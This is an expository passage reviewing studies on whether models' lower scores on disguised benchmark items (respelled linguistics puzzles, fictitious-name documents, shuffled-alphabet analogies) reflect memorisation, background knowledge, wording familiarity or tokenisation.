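A lower score on disguised questions may not mean that some of the original answers came from memory. In the planning experiments, models did worse under new names even on tasks they had never seen.

To explain a drop in score, a tester first needs a fair comparison, such as a paired design, in which a model gets the same problem with and without its familiar names. Both versions require the same steps, so the difference between the scores measures the effect of familiarity. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier benchmark for asking one set of questions about real documents and a different set about fictitious ones. Models did worse on the fictitious documents, but those questions may simply have been harder.

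### Respelling a language without breaking the puzzle

Khouja, Yang and colleagues built such pairs for *LingOly-TOO* (2025, revised March 2026) from 82 puzzles set by the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students. A puzzle gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new examples. The researchers respelled each language in up to six ways. Including the original versions, this gave 6,995 answers to score.

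Replacing letters at random would ruin many puzzles. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" has four forms, and the last vowel before it determines which one is correct: "-siz" after *e* or *i*, "-suz" after *o* or *u*, "-süz" after *ö* or *ü*, and "-sız" after *a* or *ı* (an *i* without a dot). The suffix always takes its vowel from the same pair as the vowel before it. A respelling can therefore exchange whole pairs. Suppose *e* and *i* become *o* and *u*, which become *ö* and *ü*, which become *a* and *ı*, which become *e* and *i*:

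| Meaning | Turkish | Respelled (vowels only) |
|---|---|---|
| without a house | evsiz | ovsuz |
| without salt | tuzsuz | tüzsüz |
| without milk | sütsüz | sıtsız |
| without a hat | şapkasız | şepkesiz |

The suffix vowel still matches the vowel before it, and a solver can find this rule in the same way. If each vowel had changed independently, "evsiz" might have become "ovsız", and a solver would have had to learn arbitrary combinations instead.

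Each puzzle needs its own restrictions on how letters can be swapped. If the solution depends on the pairs *p*–*b*, *t*–*d* and *k*–*g*, each pair has to stay together, and there are 3! = 6 ways to arrange them. If a solver only needs to know that *p*, *t* and *k* belong to one class of sounds and *b*, *d* and *g* to another, there are 3! × 3! = 36 ways. The researchers also kept words that resemble English if solvers needed them. One Swedish puzzle asks for an adjective related to an English one, and nobody could find it if "lite" no longer looked like "little". Finally, they removed the names of the languages. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still led to the answers.

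The benchmark gives a model two scores, one for the original puzzles (*M*_og) and one for the respelled, or "obfuscated", puzzles (*M*_obf). Both have the form

*M* = (1/82) Σᵢ (1/*n*ᵢ) Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ,

where *n*ᵢ is the number of questions in puzzle *i*, and *s*ᵢⱼ is the share of the parts of question *j* that the model answers exactly right. For *M*_obf, *s*ᵢⱼ is an average over the respellings. The best score fell from about 0.59 on the originals to 0.48 on the respelled puzzles, where GPT-5 came first. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and is no longer current.

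Khouja and colleagues also counted only the version of each question that the model did worst on, which reduced GPT-5's score to 0.29. They take this as a sign of brittle reasoning. But the worst of several attempts is usually below average even if the spelling makes no difference. A model that gets a question right 90% of the time, whatever the spelling, will get it right six times in a row only 53% of the time.

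### Puzzles without the information needed to solve them

A model that knows Welsh can translate into Welsh without studying the examples in a puzzle. To see how much models could do without reasoning, Khouja and colleagues removed the information a solver needs and asked the questions anyway. These are the scores of two models, both long out of date:

| Type of answer (share of answers) | GPT-4o, original | GPT-4o, respelled | Llama 3.3 70B, original | Llama 3.3 70B, respelled |
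|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit (13.9%) | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Single character (14%) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Yes or no (0.6%) | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Other (71.6%) | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| All | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The row for other answers is the most informative, because they are hard to guess. GPT-4o got 7% of these right in the original spelling and 1% after respelling. For instance, it correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" as "Aeth meddyg i Gymru". It must have used something it had learned in training, though this could have been either Welsh or the published answer to the puzzle. (The yes-or-no scores swing widely, but only about six of the original answers are of this type.)

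The control shows what a model can do from memory alone, but not how often it relies on memory when it also has the examples. A model that knows some Welsh may still work from the examples.

*Load-Bearing Context* takes a finer approach and deletes a single example from each puzzle. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains the word *hoti* ("is"), and two questions depend on it. The researchers scored each example by the number of questions that need a word found nowhere else:

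*D*(*j*) = number of questions that need a word found only in example *j*.

In 46 of 53 puzzles, at least one example had a score above zero. The highest-scoring example was deleted in one version and a random example in another. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were told to answer "N/A" if information was missing, but they rarely did. In 21 puzzles, Gemini did at least as well after a deletion that it separately judged to make the original answers impossible to derive. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70% to 90%.

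This suggests memory, but there are other possible explanations. Each score covers a whole puzzle, while a deletion may affect only one or two questions. If Gemini got those wrong in both versions, its score would stay the same. It also attempted each version only once, so the Cherokee result may be chance. A missing word may also share a stem with words that remain, so a good solver could reconstruct it. The researchers don't claim to have separated memory from inference.

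### New puzzles and widely spoken languages

Respelling lowered scores even on puzzles whose answers the models could not have memorised. Khouja and colleagues obtained five puzzles from the 2025 olympiad before they appeared online. When these were respelled, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 0.25 to 0.20, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0.25 to 0.15, GPT-4o from 0.16 to 0.09 and o3-mini from 0.10 to 0.08. Five puzzles are too few to measure the size of the effect, but all four models did worse, which should not have happened if respelling only stopped them recalling published answers.

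The models could still have known something about the languages. Across the main benchmark, respelling lowered scores most on puzzles in the languages they were most likely to know something about. Scores fell by 0.59 on the Japanese and Finnish puzzles and by 0.57 on the Italian one, whereas some respellings of the Tadaksahak and Navajo puzzles raised scores.

The researchers used the number of speakers as a rough measure of how much text in a language a model was trained on. On the two hardest levels, scores dropped significantly more for puzzles in more widely spoken languages. One explanation they offer is that a model that can't work out a hard puzzle falls back on guessing, and guesses better in a language it was trained on more. Number of speakers is an imperfect measure, since some languages with many speakers have little written text.

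### Respelled puzzles given to people

A respelled puzzle might also be harder for someone who has never seen the language. To test this, Khouja and colleagues gave six of the easier puzzles to 172 people with university degrees who spoke only English. Half got an original and half a respelled version, and each person worked on one puzzle for 30 to 45 minutes.

The average score fell by 5.7 percentage points, from 21.7% to 16.0%, or about a quarter. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 12 points. Khouja and colleagues suggest that the respelled words looked stranger and people put in less effort. Participants who got a respelled puzzle did spend somewhat less time on it, though this difference was not statistically significant either. Knowing English may also have helped with some of the original puzzles. In the Umbrian puzzle, for example, the Latin word *populum*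 resembles "population".

The researchers compared these scores with the average of the models they tested:

| Puzzle | People, original → respelled | Models, original → respelled |
|---|---|---|
| Warlpiri | 39.9% → 44.6% | 46.7% → 27.7% |
| Ligurian | 22.9% → 24.8% | 44.8% → 16.9% |
| Umbrian | 18.7% → 11.5% | 30.0% → 18.7% |
| Tariana | 7.1% → 0.0% | 14.1% → 4.1% |
| Amele | 15.0% → 3.3% | 7.5% → 3.0% |
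| Kabyle | 27.7% → 12.0% | 24.0% → 19.6% |
| All | 21.7% → 16.0% | 27.8% → 15.0% |

The models lost 12.8 points, more than twice as much as the people. Models lost the most on Ligurian and Warlpiri, where people did slightly better after respelling, and the least on Kabyle, where people lost the most. Each human group had only about 15 people, so the differences for single puzzles are unreliable. But if the pattern is real, respelling made the puzzles harder for models and people for different reasons.

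In another comparison by Khouja and colleagues on the same puzzles, presumably with a different set of models, the average model lost 8.6 points. Reasoning models lost only 5.8, about the same as people. So a reasoning model may do worse on easy puzzles after respelling for reasons unrelated to memory of the language.

### Newer models on unseen puzzles

The models in *LingOly-TOO* did poorly on hard linguistics puzzles even in the original spelling, but newer models do much better. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the five individual problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad before anyone outside the contest had seen them. Members of the official jury graded the best answers by the same criteria as the students' answers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5, above the 70.0 required for a gold medal, and would have come fourth among 255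 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached the silver-medal level with 60.5.

These scores can't come from memorised solutions. Knowledge of the languages could still have contributed, so the researchers removed each language's name and background, such as its family and region. Seven models' scores changed by between −11.7 and +7.4 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Opus 4.8 lost 3.0 points, with a 95% interval of −15.2 to +10.0, so a sizeable effect remains possible.

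Only the problem about Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, became significantly harder across the models. The language's name contains a clue, because *dnye* means "language" and one of the questions requires that word. A student could use the same clue, so the lower score is not evidence of memorisation.

Removing the language's name is a weaker disguise than respelling its words, since a model may still recognise them. When Sánchez and colleagues asked nine models to pick out the real word of a language from four options, they scored between 37.5% and 75%, compared with 25% for guessing. But models that recognised more words did not always do better on the problems. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest recognition score, at 75%, but Opus 4.8 solved the problems better despite scoring only 52.5% on recognition.

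### Real documents with fictitious names

Linguistics puzzles are unusual because a model that knows the language can answer without reasoning at all. *MemoReason* applies the paired design to ordinary reading. Tighidet and colleagues took the introductions of 100 documents, mostly Wikipedia articles on well-known subjects such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of each document by replacing all the names, dates and numbers.

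One fictitious passage describes Velanthor, a country that was liberated in 1938 and had a short-lived commonwealth before Tarvien Molquesp formed the present "Sovereign Pact Stability Council" in 1949. The question is how many years passed between the liberation and the council's formation, and the answer is 11. The original is recognisably about France, which was liberated in 1944 and where Charles de Gaulle founded the Fifth Republic in 1958, so its answer is 14. Both versions require subtracting the earlier year from the later one.

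The replacements had to follow rules so that the documents still made sense. If nine injured and five dead added up to fourteen casualties in the original, the new numbers also had to add up. Events had to stay in the same order. A language model drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people checked them. They corrected almost half of the questions and answers.

Each document has four types of question: finding a stated fact, arithmetic, reasoning about dates, and other inferences. For every type, there is one question whose answer changes with the names and numbers, one whose answer stays the same, and one that the document does not answer. All nine models did worse on the reasoning questions whose answers changed. The table gives the size of the drop in percentage points:

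| Type of reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Range across nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7.2 | 1.4 to 7.2 |
| Dates | 6.7 | 2.6 to 15.6 |
| Other inferences | 9.6 | 7.4 to 15.7 |
| All three | 7.8 | 6.5 to 8.1 |

The largest drop reported in the paper's summary, 15.7%, came from one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, on one type of question. A typical drop is about seven points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate model, and its score on all 1,200 questions fell only from 95.7% to 92.3%, but it still made 1.78 times as many errors on the disguised questions.

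Familiar names helped Sonnet 4.6 on balance, but pairing the two versions of each question shows that some became easier without them. The model got the fictitious version wrong for 5.5% of the questions it answered correctly in the real version, and the real version wrong for 2.1% of those it answered correctly in the fictitious version.

The results were much less clear for reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same. Scores changed by between minus 6.0 and plus 1.5 points, and only three models did significantly worse. If unfamiliar names simply made a document harder to read, scores should have fallen on both kinds of question. Knowing the real answer may have helped with the originals, or questions with unchanging answers may have been less affected by the unfamiliar names for some other reason.

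### How often the wrong answer was the real one

A model that ignored the passage about Velanthor and recalled French history would answer 14. Tighidet and colleagues checked how often a model's wrong answers matched the real-world fact. They report rates between 1.0% and 3.2% for reasoning questions and conclude that recalling the answer is not the main problem. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered 9, which is wrong for both Velanthor and France.

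The reported rates understate how common such answers were, because they are averages over all the questions, and a question that a model never got wrong counts as zero. Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 2.0%, but with 300 questions in ten versions each, up to 60 of its 325 wrong answers (about 19%) could have been real-world facts. That still leaves at least four fifths of its errors unexplained by simple recall.

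The passage about Velanthor does not mention France, so a model that could recall the French dates has no reason to think of them. It would lose the benefit of its memory without ever giving the real-world answer. The researchers therefore tested four models on documents that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate of real-world answers remained between 2.0% and 3.2%. For Sonnet 4.6, this means that at most 28% of the wrong answers were real-world facts, so direct recall was not its usual mistake even when the real names were present.

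Two further results make the cause harder to identify. If models benefited from having read a name often, scores should drop more on documents with common names. The researchers found no clear relationship between a name's frequency and the size of the drop for OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose training data are public. More reasoning also didn't remove the gap. GPT-OSS-20B lost 3.1 points at its lowest reasoning setting and about 4.4 at the two higher ones.

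### An early benchmark that replaced terms with definitions

*Reasoning or Simply Next Token Prediction?* (Wang, Kantor and colleagues, 2024) introduced MMLU-SR, which replaces important terms in MMLU questions with unrelated words and supplies definitions. "Hat", for example, stood for "enzyme assay" and was defined as any laboratory technique for measuring enzyme activity in a sample. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 67.7% on the original questions, 61.6% with terms replaced only in the questions, and 45.9% with terms replaced in both questions and answer options. Two other models of the time also did worse, though these scores are now only of historical interest.

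Wang and colleagues interpret the drop as poor comprehension, but a definition may leave out information that the original term conveyed. One of their original questions named Tay-Sachs disease. The disguised version only described it, and ChatGPT-4 took it for Huntington's disease, which is also genetic. The model had to identify the disease from the description, an extra step that Khouja and colleagues and Tighidet and colleagues tried to avoid.

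### Three explanations for a drop

A model can do worse on disguised questions because it had memorised the original items, because background knowledge had helped it, or because familiar wording had made the reasoning easier. As a rough approximation, the drop is a sum,

*o* − *d* = *m* + *k* + *w*,

where *o* and *d* are now the average scores on the original and disguised questions, *m* is the part due to memorised items, *k* the part due to background knowledge and *w* the part due to wording. The reverse inference is correct if *m* or *k* is above zero. It fails if the whole drop is *w*. Someone who uses it to accuse a developer of training on the test needs *m* in particular.

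Different tests separate these explanations:

| Test | Memorised items | Background knowledge | Familiar wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, then disguised | No drop | Drop | Drop |
| Original questions with essential information removed | Many correct answers | Some correct answers | No more than guessing |
| People who don't know the subject | No drop | No drop | Possible drop |

The drop on the unpublished olympiad puzzles can't be due to *m*. The same is true of most of the drop in *MemoReason*, because its questions were newly written, although its documents were probably in the training data. GPT-4o's Welsh translation could belong to *m* or *k*. The larger drops in widely spoken languages are good evidence for *k*, because wording alone doesn't obviously explain that pattern.

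The trial with people is the best evidence for *w*, but it doesn't give a reliable figure for models. If the 5.7 points people lost carried over to models, they would account for a little under half of the 12.8 points models lost in the first comparison. But models and people lost points on different puzzles. Models may also have difficulties that people don't, such as handling the way respelled words split into tokens.

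Equal scores on both versions don't rule out memory either. A strong model might decipher the respelled Italian, and its knowledge of the language would then help it with both.

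## Other reasons why models fail with invented symbols

A model can fail a nonsense-word question even if it can do the reasoning the question is meant to test. The tokenizer may split the new symbols awkwardly, or the symbols may require a separate skill, such as working out a letter's position in an unfamiliar alphabet.

### Counting letters inside tokens

For Gemma4-31B, an open model from Google, "undeclared" consists of three tokens, "unde", "cl" and "ared". To count the letters without spelling the word out, the model has to retrieve each token's length and add the three lengths. The correct total is 4 + 2 + 4 = 10, but Gemma answered 11.

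The example comes from *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on simple text operations, such as counting the letters in a string or deciding whether it reads the same backwards. Five of the six tasks used both English words and random strings of the same lengths. Longer strings are harder to count, so matching the lengths rules out length as the cause of any difference in scores.

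One possible cause of failure is that random strings split into more tokens than English words of the same length. English words averaged 3.2 characters per token and random strings 1.9, because few long tokens match random letters. Ten letters take about 3.4 tokens in English and 5.4 in a random string.

Larni and colleagues compared scores on English and random strings in 197 combinations of model, task and settings. In 25 of them, the gap was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, and in 23 of those 25 the random strings were easier. Qwen3.5-9B, given four worked examples, correctly counted the letters in 79% of the English words and 97% of the random strings. The other 172 comparisons don't show that the two kinds of string are equally hard, because many of the models got nearly full marks on both, and 32 of the 197 comparisons came from a task on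 which every model got almost everything wrong.

The researchers attribute the advantage of random strings to tokenisation rather than familiarity. They report that models with no thinking mode switched on correctly counted 97.7% of English words that were a single token, but only 46.2% of those with six or more. Words with more tokens are usually longer too, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. They also found that random strings were easier than English words with the same number of tokens, but those random strings would have been shorter. The comparison at equal lengths is more convincing.

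Short tokens help with questions about letters, but the question about Max depends on whole words. A solver has to treat "wumpus" as one name and recognise it each time it appears. If "tltezi" consists of four tokens, the model has to keep them together and avoid confusing the name with another string that shares some of those tokens. Random strings should therefore make this kind of question harder, if they have any effect.

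One result in *SyntaxBench* fits this prediction. In one setting, DeepSeek-R1-32B found and copied out the longest item in 53% of the English lists and 33.5% of the random ones. But almost all the other models did better with random lists. The planning experiment by Debnath and colleagues also fits, since moves became malformed as meaningless strings replaced the names, though tokens are only one possible explanation.

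Models that write out their reasoning can avoid most errors with letters, presumably by spelling the word out. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models answered letter-counting questions correctly 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% of the time with it. GPT-5.4-mini rose from 32.6% to 96.0%, while two Claude models made no mistakes in either setting. The test had only five questions, each repeated 100 times per model and setting.

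### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

A letter-string analogy is a puzzle such as "abc is to abd as ijk is to ?" Most people answer "ijl", because the last letter has moved one place along the alphabet. "Ijd" is also defensible, since the rule could be to replace the last letter with "d". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles to study analogy using very little knowledge. But a solver does need to know the order of the alphabet, and this became central to a dispute about language models.

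The dispute began with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022; journal version 2023), by the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu. Their letter puzzles used six kinds of change, including replacing a letter with the next or previous one in the alphabet, removing a duplicate and sorting. GPT-3 outscored the average of 57 students on most types of puzzle. The psychologists concluded that it had developed an ability to reason by analogy without training for the task.

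Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have seen such puzzles in training, since several web pages discuss them. To make new ones, they shuffled the alphabet:

> xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

The puzzle "qahv is to qahm as kwbf is to ?" uses an alphabet in which "v" is followed by "g" and then "m", so the last letter moves two places. The two letters after "f" are "z" and "t", and the answer is "kwbt". The prompt includes the whole alphabet, so a solver doesn't have to remember it.

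When the puzzles combined the shuffled alphabet with two-place steps, GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right for four of the six kinds of change. It did about as well as before at removing duplicates and sorting, which only require letters already in the puzzle. The 121 students who took the same test still did well.

Hodel and West concluded that GPT-3's success with the normal alphabet came from its training data. They had checked whether it could handle the shuffled alphabet, but to pass, it only had to keep at least 30% of its original accuracy on easier puzzles. It failed even this test on puzzles that move a letter backwards. Their results are therefore also compatible with a model that understood the analogies but often lost track of the letter order in the shuffled alphabet.

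Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the alphabet with a list of symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, including the normal one, people solved 75% of the analogy puzzles, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with the reordered ones and worse still with symbols.

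They also used a better check, based on an idea from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), a study of familiar tasks under changed rules. They gave each model an alphabet and asked which letter came before or after a given one. GPT-4 was right at least 93% of the time in every kind of alphabet, and usually close to 100%. It could evidently apply "next" and "previous" in the new alphabets, but it often failed to solve analogies that depended on them.

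*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that people's advantage was large only on the simplest puzzles. When the puzzles had one complication, such as a reversed sequence, people solved 36% and GPT-3 solved 33%.

The second qualification is that new symbols did little harm to GPT-4's performance when it did not have to learn an order for them. Lewis and Mitchell tested it on puzzles in which the solver fills a gap in a grid of digits, and it scored 81% with digits and 79% when symbols replaced them. They had left out the grids in which digits count upwards, because the symbols had no order.

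### GPT-4 with and without code

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the critics had made the puzzles depend on counting. They argued that a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the shuffled alphabet, and language models are known to count badly. They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs.

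On the puzzle about "kwbf", GPT-4 wrote a program that looked up the positions of the letters. Counting from one, "qahv" is 13, 14, 15, 16 and "qahm" is 13, 14, 15, 18. GPT-4 found that only the last position had increased, by two, and used a second program to find the letter two places after "f". It was not told to use code or to look for positions.

GPT-4 did about as well as the human participants when it used code, but solved only 21.7% of the puzzles without it. Webb and colleagues also told the version with code not to use it, and it scored 22.5%, so the improvement did not come from another difference between the two versions. GPT-4 also did better when it reasoned in writing without code, but still worse than people.

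Two further results suggest that counting is a source of the errors. When asked how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time, although the letters were never more than two places apart. GPT-4 also failed nine of ten puzzles that extend a sequence with a letter two places further on, even though it could run code. In those nine, it assumed that the step was one place instead of using code to measure it in the example. In the tenth, it measured the step and solved the puzzle.

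Hodel and West's puzzles were online before the training cutoff of the GPT-4 version tested, so the model could have seen them. Webb and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a new shuffled alphabet in the 2024 preprint of their reply, and GPT-4 with code did almost exactly as well as before.

### Does the puzzle require counting?

Lewis and Mitchell dispute that solving the puzzles requires converting letters into positions. A solver needs to know which letters follow "f" in the shuffled alphabet, not that "f" is the seventh letter. They add that counting goes against the purpose of the puzzles, which Hofstadter designed to avoid arithmetic. They also point out that code helped less with sorting and with repairing a sequence, where numbers are less useful.

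They are right about what the puzzle requires, but GPT-4 may have relied on a method that the puzzle doesn't require. Its results on the two simpler tests are less contradictory than they seem. A model can name the letter after "f" by finding "f" in the list and copying what follows, which is what an induction head does, but to say how far "m" is from "v", it has to keep track of the letters in between.

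The experiment with code also has a weakness. Besides counting, the program replaced an unfamiliar alphabet with ordinary numbers, whose order GPT-4 knew well. This would also help a model that could reason only about familiar material. Webb and colleagues accept that the program made the puzzle more familiar, but they answer that people often solve new problems this way and that GPT-4 made the conversion without being told to.

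Lewis and Mitchell's experiments showed that three early models could not apply their skill to new alphabets as people did. Webb and colleagues showed that this failure is poor evidence that models can't see the analogy, since GPT-4 could find the rule, explain it and apply it when a program supplied the positions in the alphabet. Neither result shows whether GPT-3's original answers came from memory.

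### Children, adults and later models

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) gave simple letter-string analogies to adults, children aged seven to nine, and four models from 2024. Each person solved five puzzles in the Latin alphabet, five in the Greek alphabet and five with an ordered list of symbols that began "\* @ % !". One symbol puzzle was "\* @ is to \* % as ~ $ is to ?", and the answer is "~ {" because "{" comes after "$" in the list.

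| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

All four models did worse as the alphabet became less familiar, while the children did not. GPT-4o did much better than the children with the Latin alphabet but much worse with symbols.

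Stevenson and colleagues then tested the skills involved separately. Claude 3.5 could name neighbouring letters about equally well in all three alphabets, so this skill alone doesn't explain why its analogy scores fell. All the models were worse at naming a letter two places away than the one next to it. They had no trouble with rules that only repeated a letter, even in the new alphabets. As with the grids of digits, the models mainly had difficulty using an unfamiliar order.

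The models could write no more than ten tokens per answer, which left no room to work through the list, while the children had as long as they needed. The comparison therefore shows what these models could do almost immediately. The models are also long out of date.

Models can choose the wrong letter even when the alphabet is in its familiar order. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested small open models on puzzles that replace the first letter of a sequence with the one before it in the alphabet, as in "bcd" to "acd". After two examples, a Gemma model seemed to identify which letter to leave alone. It always got the unchanged last letter right, but got the changed first letter right only 23.6% of the time.

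Current reasoning models should find the shuffled alphabet much easier, since they now make few mistakes when counting letters. Webb and colleagues blamed GPT-4's failures on weakness in this kind of skill. Keeping count over a long text is harder. Nearly every model failed the *SyntaxBench* task of copying a passage from a document of 200 to 500 words, given only the positions of the passage's first and last characters. With four worked examples, the best score was 6.75%. These were open models without tools, and one line of code can do the task.

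Mitchell, one of the critics in the dispute, said in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) that reasoning in writing improves models' accuracy, but that the written steps don't necessarily reflect what happens inside the model. Researchers interviewed for the same article accepted that failures found in smaller open models may not carry over to the newest ones.

### Checking why a model failed

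To check whether tokenization is causing errors, a tester can run the names through the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Ideally, the names in the original and disguised questions would have the same number of tokens. This is hard to arrange when the original name is a single token, such as "cat", because almost any invented word will take more than one. The tester can instead compare invented words of two tokens each with invented words of five. Neither set has a meaning, so a lower score with the five-token words would suggest that tokenization contributes to the errors. The tokenizers of some commercial models are secret, so the tester can only estimate how they split words.

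A separate test of the new symbols shows how much of a failure they could explain. Suppose a model performs a basic operation, such as finding the previous letter, with accuracy *a*, and a puzzle requires it *m* times. If the errors are independent and the model does everything else perfectly, it will score about

*S* = *a*ᵐ.

Solving a puzzle that moves a letter back one place requires finding the previous letter about twice, once to understand the example and once to apply the rule. In Lewis and Mitchell's tests, GPT-3.5 found the previous letter 75% of the time when the shuffling had moved at least one of the two letters, so even if it understood every analogy, it could be expected to solve only about 56% of these puzzles. GPT-4 was right 97% of the time and could be expected to solve about 94%, so errors in this operation can't explain most of its failures. But if GPT-4 was trying to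 work out the distances between letters, which it did correctly 10.8% of the time, low scores would be expected.

It therefore matters which operation the tester chooses to test. A tester who isn't sure which one the model uses can remove the need for an operation, for example by printing each letter's position beside it in the alphabet so that the model doesn't have to count. If the model still fails, counting was probably not the main obstacle.

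Using several sets of names guards against an unlucky choice, which can matter a lot, as it did for QwQ-32B in Blocksworld. Some of the difference between sets is due to chance. With 100 questions per set and a true accuracy of 70%, two sets will rarely differ by more than about 13 percentage points, so a much larger gap suggests that the names matter. The tester still has to check that the model didn't get the better score by recognising a known puzzle, as QwQ did with random strings.

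Giving people the same questions shows whether the disguise makes them harder in general. In the trial with respelled linguistics puzzles, people's scores fell by about a quarter. With letter-string analogies, their scores hardly changed, so the new alphabets did not make the analogies much harder to understand. But people don't read in tokens, and they can run a finger along a printed alphabet to keep their place. A model may therefore still have trouble with tokenisation or with keeping its place in the alphabet, even when human scores hold steady.

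Hodel and West, whose experiment included students, caution against drawing strong conclusions from such comparisons. They point out that adults would probably do better than children on these puzzles, but that nobody would conclude from this that children can't reason.
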